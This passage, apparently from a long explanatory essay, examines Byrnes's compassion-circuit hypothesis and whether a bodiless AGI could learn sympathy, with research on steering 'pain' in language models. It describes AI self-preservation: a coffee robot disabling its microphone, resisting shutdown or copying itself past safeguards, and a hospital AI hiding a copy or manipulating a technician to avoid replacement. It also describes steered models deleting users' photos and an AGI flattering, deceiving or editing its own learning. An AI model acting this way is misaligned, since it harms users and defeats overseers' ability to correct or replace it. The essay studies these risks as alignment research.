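|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom wincing | 2 | 1 | −3 | −6 |
| A neighbour wincing | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
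| Someone she hates wincing | 2 | −1 | −3 | 6 |
| Tom once the pain has gone | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ana can get from −6 to 0 by fetching ice for Tom's ankle. When she does, her learning subsystem strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before the improvement. After many such episodes, she wants her friends to be free of pain, and wants this for its own sake, as the child in the earlier example wanted her yogurt drink.

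The multiplication could also explain how someone can be vulnerable and still callous. If a person's arousal hardly rises around other people, the product stays close to zero whatever those people are feeling, while the person still feels hunger and pain at full strength. Byrnes suspects this is the root of sociopathy. It would explain how Jack Henry Abbott, who had a body like anyone else's, could know some emotions only through words.

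*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a simpler explanation of kindness. On this view, people constantly simulate one another to get along, and simulating someone, even a stranger, brings with it a weak drive to do what that person would like. An AI that was good at simulating people might then acquire much of this drive without anyone programming it in.

Byrnes doubts that such a drive would last, and he uses the fear of spiders to explain why. If only the sight of a spider brought punishment, someone who saw one could close their eyes and feel better, and they would soon learn not to worry about a spider they couldn't see. People do stay worried, so Byrnes concludes that the reward function itself must respond to the belief that a spider is nearby. Similarly, a learner that disliked other people's pain only because it resembled its own would eventually learn to tell the two apart.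 This argument is strong for a machine that never stops learning from reward, as Byrnes expects of a brain-like AGI, but weaker for a system whose training has ended.

### Sympathy and approval

The circuit produces four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whom that person is thinking about:

| | Thinking about something else | Thinking about Ana |
|---|---|---|
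| Friend | Sympathy reward: Ana wants Tom to feel good | Approval reward: Ana wants Tom to feel good about her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: Ana wants the enemy to suffer | Provocation reward: Ana wants to pick a fight |

So far, Ana has experienced sympathy reward. Approval reward needs no extra machinery. When Tom looks up and meets her eyes, the eye contact strongly activates her person detectors while Tom is thinking about her. If he looks glad to see her, she gets a reward right afterward. The same thing happens when someone turns to face her or says "hey". According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), the effect is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. After enough of these moments, Ana wants people to like her. She can also get a little of the reward by imagining how she would look to someone she admires,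 and Byrnes thinks pride grows out of this.

Approval reward would explain why people often feel better after helping someone than they did before they came across the problem. In the simplified table, relieving Tom's pain only brings Ana back to zero, and his gratitude then takes her above it.

People vary in how much they want to help and how much they want admiration, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that one circuit produces both. Byrnes replies that the balance depends on when the circuit fires. Someone who barely reacts to an overheard voice but reacts strongly to eye contact will learn mostly to seek approval. He suggests that many autistic people show the opposite pattern because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, though this is speculation about a varied group. He also predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will care more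 about status relative to compassion, but says he hasn't checked.

### What sympathy would do by itself

Sympathy reward depends on how Tom seems to feel, which can differ from what he wants. If he wants to hobble to the end of his route because finishing matters to him, sympathy gives Ana a reason to stop him. It would also give her a reason to secretly drug his drink to make him cheerful against his wishes. Byrnes thinks the same motive helped make lobotomies acceptable. He argues that people mostly resist it because of approval reward, as Ana might when she pictures Tom's face on finding out about the drug.

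An AGI with only sympathy reward wouldn't have this restraint. Its reward would rise with people's apparent pleasure, and their objections would count only as displeasure, which a drug could remove. It would also have a reason to gain power, since people might otherwise switch it off and stop it from producing more pleasure. Byrnes imagines such a machine strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, or killing everyone and filling the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. He thinks the vast majority of people would reject such a future, though he doesn't consider it the worst possible one.

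Looking away is another, easier way to avoid the punishment of seeing someone suffer. Ana could cross the street, or persuade herself that Tom is exaggerating or that he isn't really her friend. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. Part of his explanation is that anxiety pulls their attention back. Another part is approval reward. People enjoy thinking of themselves as someone others would admire for being compassionate, so if he is right, even ordinary kindness depends partly on wanting to be liked.

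A powerful AGI with a drive for approval could flatter people, deceive them or alter their brains so that they admired it more. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes debates with himself whether this drive would restrain an AGI that nobody could catch. He first gives the pessimistic view that people are honest because they might get caught, then replies that they can also take pride in honesty for its own sake, or care what a cartoon character, who can't be brainwashed, would think of them. He concludes that some such motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if developers set things up in a particular way, which he has only partly worked out.

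He also suggests that some strength of sympathy should work. Sympathy overrides everything else if it is strong enough and does nothing if it is weak enough, so somewhere in between it should matter without taking over. He accepts that this argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows what the right strength would be.

### How well the circuit is supported

Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his account. He calls the innate detectors, the learned predictors, and the division into learning and steering subsystems "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the role of attention, including the moment when Ana ignores her own body. He describes the compassion circuit built from these parts as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". He is therefore least sure of the friend-or-enemy setting and the scaling by arousal, which turn an awareness of Tom's pain into concern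 about it.

Earlier in 2024, he proposed a different solution in *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?* but soon dropped it for the present one. The third version of the preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still describes the account as a sketch. He has since said that separate groups of cells probably handle friends and enemies, although he still thinks sympathy and approval come from the same circuit. Nobody has located the key components, but he guesses that the flag and the friend-or-enemy setting are both somewhere in the medial hypothalamus.

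The animal evidence Byrnes cites comes mainly from rats. Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats would choose the arm of a T-shaped maze that helped another rat. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats released others from restraints but, as Byrnes reads the results, only those they felt friendly towards. This fits a circuit with a friend-or-enemy setting. However, Byrnes concedes that neither result requires his circuit, because a happy squeak might be directly rewarding to a rat. He also looked for evidence on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate, as the enemy half of the circuit would predict, but couldn't immediately find any.

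In the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a reader suggested that the human brain might recognise facial expressions innately, without predictors trained on one's own feelings. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is a good reason to doubt that these intuitions depend mainly on seeing faces, but the brain might still recognise some sounds innately, and Byrnes lists screaming among the things that the steering subsystem may detect this way.

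To find the flag, Byrnes suggests starting with one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, tracing where its signals go and studying each destination. A complete wiring map of the mouse brain, which he thinks is possible within years, would speed this up. Once researchers had candidate cells, they could switch them off in a rat. If he is right, the rat should still react normally to its own pain but lose much of its motivation to free a trapped companion. If the rat kept helping as before, that would suggest that something simpler, such as the squeak, motivates it to help.

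Arousal is easier to study in people because their pupils widen within about a second when it rises. Researchers could test whether people whose pupils react more strongly to a particular friend also do more to help that friend. A positive result would support the scaling step but would not show how the brain works out what the friend is feeling.

Another reader proposed a harsher test as a thought experiment, in which someone sees no human faces for months. The link between other people's expressions and that person's own feelings might decay, leaving them callous. Byrnes didn't accept this as a firm prediction, because the link might change far more slowly. Adults can still understand memories from decades earlier, which suggests that the brain's concepts stay fairly stable after early childhood.

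## The view that an AI can do without human drives

Nobody can yet write human social drives in code, so it matters whether a machine could be safe without them. Jeff Hawkins, who studies the cortex, argues that a machine without our drives would have no motive to hurt anyone. Others hope that a good upbringing would give a machine good values, as it often does with children. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI could be safe with motives quite unlike ours, provided they made it refuse to do certain things.

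### A map has no ambitions

Hawkins divides the brain much as Byrnes does. His "neocortex" is the main part of the learning subsystem, and his "old brain" is roughly the steering subsystem. In a 2021 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he said that people don't learn to want to live, because that desire is in their DNA. In his view, an artificial neocortex would understand the world without wanting anything from it. He compared it to a map, which people can use to plan a rescue or an invasion but which has no goals of its own.

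Hawkins gave the example of an intelligent car. Engineers would have to tell it what matters in driving, because it wouldn't work that out by itself. It also wouldn't get tired of driving and decide to do something else. Hawkins thinks people who fear this assume that intelligence brings animal drives with it. He does worry about people misusing AI, and about any machine that can replicate itself, but he considers these concerns separate from intelligence.

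The view seems right about greed and the fear of death. People have them because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and there is no obvious reason a machine would develop them just because it predicts well. Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would have no goals, but he replies in *Two subsystems* that a cortex by itself "was never the plan". Anyone who wants a machine to do something has to attach some equivalent of the old brain.

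Hawkins accepts this too. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said a complete system would need a physical or virtual body and some idea of what it shouldn't do, like a car that brakes for an obstacle whatever the driver is doing. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he imagines a conversation between two parts of the brain. The old brain reports hunger, the neocortex suggests two routes to food, and the old brain vetoes the one that passes through tiger territory. Robots sent to build a colony on Mars would need a similar arrangement, or they would sit idle.

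Byrnes thinks this arrangement is dangerous even without greed or fear. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. Its owner walks over to ask for tea instead. The robot's cortex predicts that it will hear the request, start wanting tea and never fetch the coffee. The part that judges plans still rates them only by whether the coffee gets fetched, so it rejects that future. The cortex then generates a plan to switch off the microphone, which is accepted because the robot would still fetch the coffee.

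A more capable robot might resist being switched off, or copy itself, for the same reason. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because the same means are useful for very different goals. Safeguards would help less than they do in a car, because the robot could try to get around them. A program that blocks copying might stop an inexperienced AGI from copying itself by accident, but a capable AGI with a reason to copy itself would look for a way past the program, unless it also wanted the program to keep working.

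The coffee robot is not hostile to its owner, but nothing in its reward would penalize it for injuring her if she were standing in its way. Byrnes expects this sort of indifference by default from AGIs without social drives.

Hawkins says he is confident because he understands the mechanism he is building. That is a good reason to listen to him about the cortex, but the danger Byrnes describes depends on the part outside the cortex, which Hawkins says much less about. His Thousand Brains Project seems to leave the question more open. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, it hopes for more input from safety researchers as its learning system, Monty, becomes more capable.

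Developers could also leave out reward and use the artificial cortex only to answer questions. Byrnes liked this idea for a month or two, then began to doubt that such a tool would be competent enough. An answer can come to mind through prediction alone, but solving a hard problem means learning which thoughts to pursue and which to drop, and he thinks people learn this through reward. Language models make his doubt less convincing, since by his own estimate they owe nearly all their competence to imitation. However, he expects people to want robots that do things, even if a tool would be safer.

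### Raising a machine in a family

If a machine needs some motives, teaching it good ones may depend on whether it responds to patient and loving adults as a human child would. Byrnes points out that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees with affection and firm boundaries, sometimes with gruesome results. The animals didn't respond as a child would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues that programmers would have to write that response themselves. He thinks unconditional kindness would be easier to program than kindness that appears only after a good childhood.

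Suppose a girl shares her toys and her father is pleased. Approval reward makes her want to share again. A machine rewarded only for increasing a bank balance could live in the same house and learn just as accurately what pleases him. It would share when that helped it increase the balance, for example by making him more likely to lend it his credit card.

In 2017, Jilk and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this problem. Researchers would first work out how human social drives operate and install them in the AGI, then raise it in a loving family. Like Byrnes, Jilk and colleagues think basic drives come before concepts and language. The AGI would already want to be liked, and the family could teach it whom to trust and when a joke hurts. Byrnes guesses that this would probably work, though he is not convinced that a family is necessary.

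In this form, the proposal relies on human drives after all, with programmers writing them in code, and adds an upbringing. The upbringing could still matter a great deal, since people with much the same drives grow up with different ideas of a good life in different cultures, and severe neglect can do lasting harm.

Byrnes expects the reward function to outweigh the upbringing in the long run, just as grown children who move to a distant city often drop their parents' habits. But he says an AGI's early values might still matter, because the AGI could do something irreversible before those values changed, or edit its own code to preserve them. Either would make the effects of a bad upbringing as hard to undo as those of a good one.

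### Safe motives that are not human

Carlsmith is replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training methods will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward. They also argue that a superintelligence that pursued even slightly wrong values as hard as it could would create a world worth almost nothing to people.

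Carlsmith accepts this last point for an AI with long-term goals, but he thinks developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and reject "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He wants an AI to reject the actions themselves, however it evaluates their long-term results.

A hospital's managers might plan to replace an AI that orders medicines, and the AI might be able to prevent this by hiding a copy of itself on another server. A human employee in a similar position might decide against this out of loyalty or shame. The AI might decide against it because it has an odd aversion to moving any file that nobody has asked it to move. Although this aversion isn't loyalty, it would still allow the managers to replace the AI.

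Carlsmith thinks such an aversion has to work only in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. He compares it to image-recognition software, which may be reliable enough for everyday use even though it misreads some altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

But the hospital AI could persuade a technician to ask for the transfer. Its aversion would then no longer apply, and it would get what it wanted. Safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. Carlsmith concedes that his argument doesn't fully deal with this problem when an AI has at least some long-term goals. He also admits that strange motives make it harder, because people can't easily predict where those motives will stop applying. A manager can predict what a loyal employee would refuse to do better than what this AI would refuse. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, yet he calls relying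 on such motives in AIs smarter than people "extremely dangerous" and wants developers to move beyond it quickly.

His case is also weaker for a brain-like AGI. Part of his optimism comes from pretraining, which gives a language model human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in its development. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely, though not certain, to shape its motives. A brain-like AGI could learn the same concepts from books, but its reward function would have to make it averse to deceiving people and keep it averse for as long as it was learning. Somebody would therefore have to write code that detected when the AGI was thinking about deception, which is the same symbol grounding problem that arose earlier with a friend's pain.

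Even if developers could keep a hospital AI without human drives from going rogue, it would be safe but not compassionate. It would order morphine when a nurse asked for it, but its refusal to go rogue would give it no reason to check for pain that nobody had noticed.

### What language models have learned about pain

Language models are a partial test of how much a machine can learn from culture alone. They have never been hungry or hurt, but they have learned from a large amount of writing by people who have. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) follows up on a 2024 finding that such models can act as if pain and pleasure motivated them.

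Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for pain inside the models. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as its activations. Tagliabue and colleagues gave 25 models 200 short sentences. Half described some form of pain, such as an injury, grief, humiliation or repeated failure. The rest shared one feature with pain without being painful, such as the threat in a frightening situation or the feeling of a heavy blanket. The researchers then calculated

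pain direction = average activations for pain sentences − average activations for the other sentences

and removed the patterns that varied most among the painless sentences. When they compared a pain sentence with a painless one, the pain sentence scored higher on this direction 93 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The direction worked about equally well in models that had only been through pretraining, so they had probably picked it up from ordinary text.

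Next, the researchers steered the models by adding the direction to their activations. The models had to continue bland sentences that ended with "I feel:", such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As the steering grew stronger, the models wrote about vague discomfort, then loneliness, then being worthless failures. They almost never mentioned a body, even when the researchers used a version of the direction associated with words like "burning".

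Tagliabue and colleagues tested the behaviour of three Qwen 2.5 models, which they had first trained to stop automatically denying that they had feelings. Each model had to press one of two buttons. In one pairing, the first button would relieve the model's pain but delete the user's poems and photos of their children, while the second would do nothing. Without steering, the two larger models never pressed the first button. When steered with the pain direction, the 32-billion-parameter model pressed it in 55 per cent of trials and the 72-billion-parameter model in 71 per cent.

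This looked like a machine hurting someone to escape its own pain. Batat (2026), in *Is AI Conscious, and Can It Feel Pain?*, quotes a headline that ran "AI can feel pain, and may harm us to make it stop". But the third version of the paper, from 31 October, rejects that reading. When relief harmed nobody, the steered 32-billion-parameter model chose it less often than the unsteered one did (56 against 86 per cent). When the button that deleted the photos offered no relief at all, the steered model pressed it more often, in 75 per cent of trials. The researchers also gave this model other choices and tried directions for other emotions at the same strength:

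| Harmful choice | Alternative | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos | Do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos | Turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos | Delete the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights | Turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

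A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, so in the last row the model was choosing to destroy itself. The pain direction seems to disrupt the model's usual avoidance of harm, whoever suffers it. The model still answered factual questions as accurately as before, so it wasn't simply confused. There is also no good evidence that it had come to prefer harm. When the researchers asked which button was better and which was worse, it named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52 per cent of prompts.

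The effect depends on a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices barely changed, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first. The researchers also tried 140 conversations in which users insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model, without steering it. The model never chose the harmful button in 560 decisions, although the pain direction is naturally active in such conversations.

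The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports that models do try to end bad experiences when they can. The two findings may be compatible, because different negative states can have different effects. Tagliabue and colleagues describe a test in which a model used a reset tool on 2 to 5 per cent of turns under the pain direction and, in separate runs, on 21 to 35 per cent under a more general negative direction.

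*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) repeated the choice between the photos and the lamp and got a similar result. The 32-billion-parameter model deleted the photos in 80 to 83 per cent of trials. Ferrara also asked models whether anything about their state had changed. In 2,880 trials with the pain direction added, the 32-billion-parameter model never named pain, although a simple classifier could read the state from its activations almost perfectly. A model's calm answer about its own state is therefore poor evidence that nothing is affecting its behaviour.

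### Learned pain and other people's pain

Most of these choices tested whether learned pain made models harm people, so they provide little evidence on whether it could make them help. The closest evidence on compassion comes from 420 short conversations in which Tagliabue and colleagues measured how active each direction was just before the model replied. In the table below, zero is a model's average across all the conversations, and the unit is one standard deviation.

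| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user mistreats or threatens the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| The user is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Ordinary conversation | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

The pain direction was least active of all (−1.43) when users described physical pain such as a broken arm or a kidney stone. The models still seemed to represent these users' distress, but as fear and negative emotion.

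In Byrnes's proposed circuit, Tom's wince activates the concept of pain that Ana learned from her own injuries. By this measure, the language models had learned a good deal about pain from text without learning that link. They might still comfort someone with a broken arm by imitating kind replies they have read. One of the button choices let the 32-billion-parameter model help the user but reduced its own access to tools. It helped in 65 per cent of trials without steering and in 76 to 100 per cent with a direction added. But random directions raised the figure too, so the increase doesn't show that learned pain makes a model kinder.

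The measurement is also uncertain. Ferrara found some support for the difference between self and other in early and middle layers, but contrary evidence in the late layers. Tagliabue and colleagues found that the difference persisted when they swapped the roles of user and assistant. The direction may therefore track harm to whoever is about to speak, rather than harm to the model in particular.

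A brain-like AGI trained mainly by reward might not show any of this. Language models write despairingly under steering at least partly because people in pain have written that way. A brain-like AGI wouldn't imitate what it read, and its reward function would determine what was bad for it, which might be a falling bank balance.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports an experiment in which researchers rewarded and punished language models in a maze unrelated to emotion. The activations that went with punishment also promoted words about failure and resembled those for negative emotions. But the models already had this pattern before the maze training, so punishment probably activated something they had learned from human writing.

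A brain-like AGI would start without human drives. It would probably learn to estimate how well it was doing, because that helps a learner choose what to do next, but the estimate would depend on the AGI's own reward. If the AGI had no social drive, a user's grief would affect that estimate only if it helped or hindered what the AGI was rewarded for.

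## What happens to compassion when bodily signals are missing

If developers installed Byrnes's compassion circuit in a brain-like AGI without pain, hunger, warmth or other bodily signals, the circuit would run, but the AGI might never learn that suffering is bad. Nobody has built such a machine, so any account of its behavior is inferred from Byrnes's hypothesis, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

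### Where the body enters the circuit

When Ana sees Tom wince, a predictor trained by her own injuries treats his pain as a kind of displeasure. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes gives the example of a punch in the stomach. Being punched teaches a predictor to trigger a cringe, and seeing someone else punched then triggers a weaker one. Someone who had never felt a blow would not have learned that cringe.

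The predictor learns that pain goes with displeasure, and this link is how Ana's brain solves the symbol grounding problem for pain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes counts pain, temperature and gentle touch among the body's internal signals, reasoning that the skin is an organ. A machine without these signals could learn a great deal about injuries, but its steering subsystem would still have no way to pick out the concept of pain.

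A single number, w, can stand for the strength of the link between the concept and displeasure. If x is how active the concept is, the predictor's output is w × x. Byrnes describes a predictor that learns from the difference between its output and what actually happened. One simple rule of this kind is

new w = old w + ½ × (actual displeasure − w × x) × x

which applies only while Ana is paying attention to her own body. Say that each injury fully activates the concept (x = 1) and brings a displeasure of 0.8. Starting from 0, w rises to 0.4 after one injury, 0.6 after two and 0.7 after three, and it soon settles very close to 0.8.

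The body also affects the other parts of the circuit, but developers could replace those more easily. Byrnes suggests in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that they could keep the friend-or-enemy setting permanently positive and use ordinary video-recognition software to choose whose approval the AGI wants. Arousal could be a number in the code, although a machine rewarded for its bank balance might then react more to a rich client's pain than to a cleaner's. The link from pain to displeasure is harder to write by hand, because programmers would have to face the symbol grounding problem themselves.

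### Four learners watch the same accident

Tom is cooking dinner for friends and grabs the handle of a hot pan with his bare hand. For anyone watching who has the circuit,

sympathy reward = −(friendship × arousal × w × feeling inferred in Tom)

This is the earlier multiplication, except that Tom's apparent feeling now depends on how much pain the observer infers and on w, the strength with which the observer's predictor links pain to displeasure. Suppose friendship is 1, arousal is 2 and Tom's pain is 5 for every observer, so only w differs.

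| Observer | w for pain | Reward when Tom burns his hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who has felt injuries | 0.8 | −8 |
| A machine that has never registered displeasure | 0 | 0 |
| A machine displeased only by failed tasks | 0 | 0 |
| A machine that had a simulated body during training | 0.8 when training ends | −8 at first |

As with the twisted ankle, Ana has a reason to help, in this case by holding Tom's hand under the cold tap.

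The machine that has never registered displeasure may have more information about burns than Ana does. It can predict the blister and recommend cool water if Tom asks. But its reward is 0 whether his hand is under the tap or still on the pan. Raising its arousal wouldn't help, because arousal multiplies the reward and any multiple of 0 is 0. Sociopaths, on Byrnes's account, have the link but too little arousal. The closest human comparison is people born unable to feel pain, though they can still learn from many other unpleasant feelings.

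The machine displeased only by failed tasks has a working predictor, but it learned from different events. Its link from failure to displeasure is 0.8, so if Tom loses a chess final and his disappointment also measures 5, the machine gets the same −8 that Ana gets from the burn. In the kitchen, it would react to the ruined dinner. It would have a reason to rescue the sauce and, if Tom wanted to keep cooking with a blistering hand, to encourage him.

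People do something similar when they give others what they would like themselves. Byrnes calls this misguided sympathy in *Social drives 1* and expects it mostly from socially inattentive people, such as a host who throws a loud surprise party for a shy friend. The host can learn better once the friend explains. The machine's mistake would be harder to correct because the machine needn't believe anything false. It could know that Tom wants a bandage more than dinner, and this knowledge wouldn't change w. A wish for Tom's approval wouldn't necessarily help either, because approval reward comes from the same circuit and would respond only to feelings of his that the machine's predictor had learned to register.

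### Losing a body after training

The machine with a simulated body started out like Ana. During training, a program sent it pain signals whenever its virtual hand touched something hot, and the machine learned the same w of 0.8. Its developers then switched the virtual body off, perhaps because it was expensive to run or because they disliked hurting the machine.

In a footnote to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he would like to leave spite out of an AGI, but he worries that omitting any major human emotion could damage the mechanism for reading other people's feelings. Such emotions might therefore be necessary at very low levels, or "only temporarily during training". If temporary pain also worked, an AGI could learn compassion during training and feel no pain afterwards.

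Whether it would work depends on whether the predictor keeps learning. Suppose it learns every time the machine sees somebody in pain. Each time, the concept of pain is active but the machine's own displeasure is now always 0, so the rule halves w, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. After ten sightings, Tom's burn would produce a reward of about −0.008. The comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* give an everyday example in which a spider jumps out of an exercise bike and leaves someone slightly nervous of exercise bikes. After the person encounters enough bikes without spiders, that link presumably disappears, or some other system overrides it.

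Ana's brain avoids this problem because her predictor learns only while she attends to her own body. The same safeguard might protect the machine. While it attended to a body that sent no signals, its concept of pain would be inactive, so x would be 0 and the rule would not change w. But the safeguard would have to be nearly perfect. If just 1 per cent of normal learning still occurred whenever the machine saw someone in pain, w would fall by half a per cent each time, and after a thousand times it would be about 0.005. Byrnes proposes having an AGI watch a lot of YouTube to trigger its sympathy, and it might soon see a thousand people in pain that way.

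Ana's safeguard may leak too, but she also stubs her toes, gets headaches and burns her tongue on soup, and each of these raises w again. If the model is right, a body teaches compassion in childhood and then keeps repairing the link that compassion depends on. A machine that had a body only during training would not get those repairs.

### Freezing what the machine has learned

The obvious remedy is to stop the predictor from learning once training ends. Brains may sometimes do this. A gosling follows whatever suitable object it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, usually its mother. Byrnes suggests that a predictor learns the mother's appearance during those hours, using signals from a crude detector of mother-like objects in the gosling's brain. He suggests that the brain then holds the predictor's error signal at zero, so nothing the gosling sees afterwards can change the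 predictor. Byrnes considers this explanation of imprinting plausible but says he hasn't read the research deeply enough to know whether it is correct.

A frozen predictor also keeps its mistakes. Goslings, for example, have imprinted on boots and boxes when no mother was nearby. If a machine's virtual body had simulated falls and burns but never breathlessness, its predictor might not link a patient's struggle to breathe with any bodily signal, and it could never learn to.

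Part of the human compassion circuit may work in a similar way throughout life. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), another essay by Byrnes, the brain's learned detector of other people updates only when somebody is actually there. This is part of his explanation for why people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even though cheating them brings no immediate sign of distress. The detector still responds to the thought of the friend but doesn't learn from the missing signs of distress.

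A link can also survive while learning continues if the predictor triggers the very reaction it predicts. If the thought of a spider makes someone's heart race, the racing heart confirms the prediction, and thousands of harmless garden spiders may never correct it. If the machine's pain predictor could likewise produce real displeasure, a prediction of 0.8 would produce displeasure of 0.8, the error would be zero, and w would not change. That would preserve sympathy as a phobia preserves fear, and it would make a mistaken link just as hard to remove. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes warns that preventing updates tends by itself to produce phobias and risk aversion. Preventing them makes a machine kind only if the reward function was already responding to the right thing.

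Even a link that never changed could stop working, because the rest of the machine would go on learning. If it read all of pain research, it might come to think in terms of dozens of specific processes in nerves and brain, and rarely use the single concept of pain it had formed in training. The link would still be attached to the old concept, and the new ones would start out neutral. Byrnes gives "callous indifference" as one possible result. People can handle such changes by imagining the new situation and noticing how they feel about it. The machine could do this only if it still had the relevant feelings.

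Byrnes calls the general problem the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Some source of information labels things as good or bad, and the labels shape an AGI's immediate reactions. If the AGI keeps learning from the labels, new technology will eventually create situations where they no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops learning from them, its reactions will gradually lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Keeping new inventions off the market wouldn't fully prevent this, because Byrnes thinks a machine could change its concepts drastically just by doing philosophy.

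Byrnes finds both options unacceptable, but if forced to choose, he mostly favours continued learning, since people already live that way. He also hopes that an AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cared about. But Ana's continued learning includes new pains of her own. A machine that kept learning without a body would receive the same label, that nothing was wrong, for every injury it thought about. Byrnes's preferred option therefore seems to need a permanent source of something like pain, which is in tension with his suggestion that some emotions might be necessary only during training.

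Foresight might help for a while. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes. Similarly, a machine that still cared about Tom could see that losing its sympathy would leave him worse off. It might ask its developers to freeze the predictor, or it might change its own learning rate. It would have to act early, because its motive for protecting w weakens as w shrinks. Its developers might also be alarmed to find that it could edit its own code.

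### Whether any kind of displeasure would do

A machine might be able to mind someone else's burn without having felt anything like one, though the argument so far has assumed otherwise. The signal Byrnes's predictor learns is pleasure or displeasure in general, which he says is closely related to the brain's overall sense of whether things are good or bad. Any learner with rewards and punishments has something similar. If a machine's abstract concept of things going badly covered both its own failures and Tom's burn, the displeasure it learned to associate with failure might carry over to the burn.

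Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) gives a reason to expect this kind of transfer. A learner can't experience every possible situation, so it has to guess the value of new ones from their resemblance to old ones. Its concepts will also tend to ignore who is involved, because keeping separate concepts for "I am hurt" and "somebody is hurt" would take at least twice as much storage and data. So when the learner sees somebody else in a state that was bad for itself, it may guess that this is bad too. According to Millidge, this could happen even with a purely selfish reward function.

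Millidge points to rats that won't pull a lever for food when doing so gives another rat a painful shock. The theory also predicts that empathy will be stronger between similar creatures, and people tend to empathise more with closely related species. This is decent evidence that animals respond to each other's pain, but all of those animals had felt pain themselves. Millidge accepts that the transfer might be weaker for an AGI that runs in a data centre and has no body like ours, but hopes that training on human writing would bring its concepts of itself and of people closer together.

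Suppose that whenever the task-driven machine fails, two concepts are active, "something is going badly" and "a task has failed". The machine has no way to tell which of them explains its displeasure, so a simple learning rule divides the credit and gives each a link of 0.4. When Tom burns his hand, only the general concept is active, and the sympathy reward is

−(1 × 2 × 0.4 × 5) = −4

This is half of what Ana gets, and probably enough to make the machine fetch some ice.

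Byrnes objects here, as he does to the Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis, that a learner would eventually tell such different things apart. His example in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) is a child who loves tofu and sees feta for the first time. She may expect to like it because it looks the same, but after one bite, her feelings about tofu no longer influence her feelings about feta. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy watching someone else get one. But the other person's hug doesn't feel like anything to the baby, so the baby's brain soon learns the difference. The two hugs still activate some of the same neurons, and Byrnes thinks the compassion circuit uses that overlap. He only denies that the overlap can keep anyone motivated.

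His argument is convincing for a learner that keeps getting corrected, but it leaves open what would correct the task-driven machine, which never gets burned and so never has the equivalent of a first bite of feta. If the machine's predictor learned only from the machine's own states, the link of 0.4 could last indefinitely. The lack of bodily experience would then help preserve sympathy, because the machine would never learn from its own experience that injuries can happen without displeasure.

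A kitchen robot might scorch its gripper every day and register no displeasure. If it classed both the scorched gripper and Tom's burned hand as things going badly, each scorch would weaken the link from that general concept to displeasure. Eventually that link would fall to 0, the link from failure would account for the whole 0.8, and the robot would pity Tom for losing at chess but not for his burn. By this reasoning, having a body that can be damaged but doesn't register damage as bad could reduce sympathy more than having no body.

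Transfer could also last if other people's suffering kept predicting something bad for the machine. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* argues that children become kind this way, since being nice to people benefits them in nearly every situation. Byrnes replies that people readily drop habits that stop benefiting them. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he started without hesitation when he was old enough. His parents' health served his own interests only until he could support himself, and he doubts that people keep caring about their parents merely out of habit. A machine whose developers rewarded it for pleasing users would be in the child's position, and its concern for users might end when it no longer needed them.

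A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thinks Byrnes gives innate drives too much credit and culture too little. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century felt that all suffering mattered equally, yet some people now feel it viscerally after living with the idea long enough. This shows that an abstract concept can acquire emotional force. But those people had been hurt many times before they encountered the idea. Someone who came to feel the badness of suffering without ever having suffered would be better evidence for transfer.

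### Indifference, misdirected sympathy and preserved sympathy

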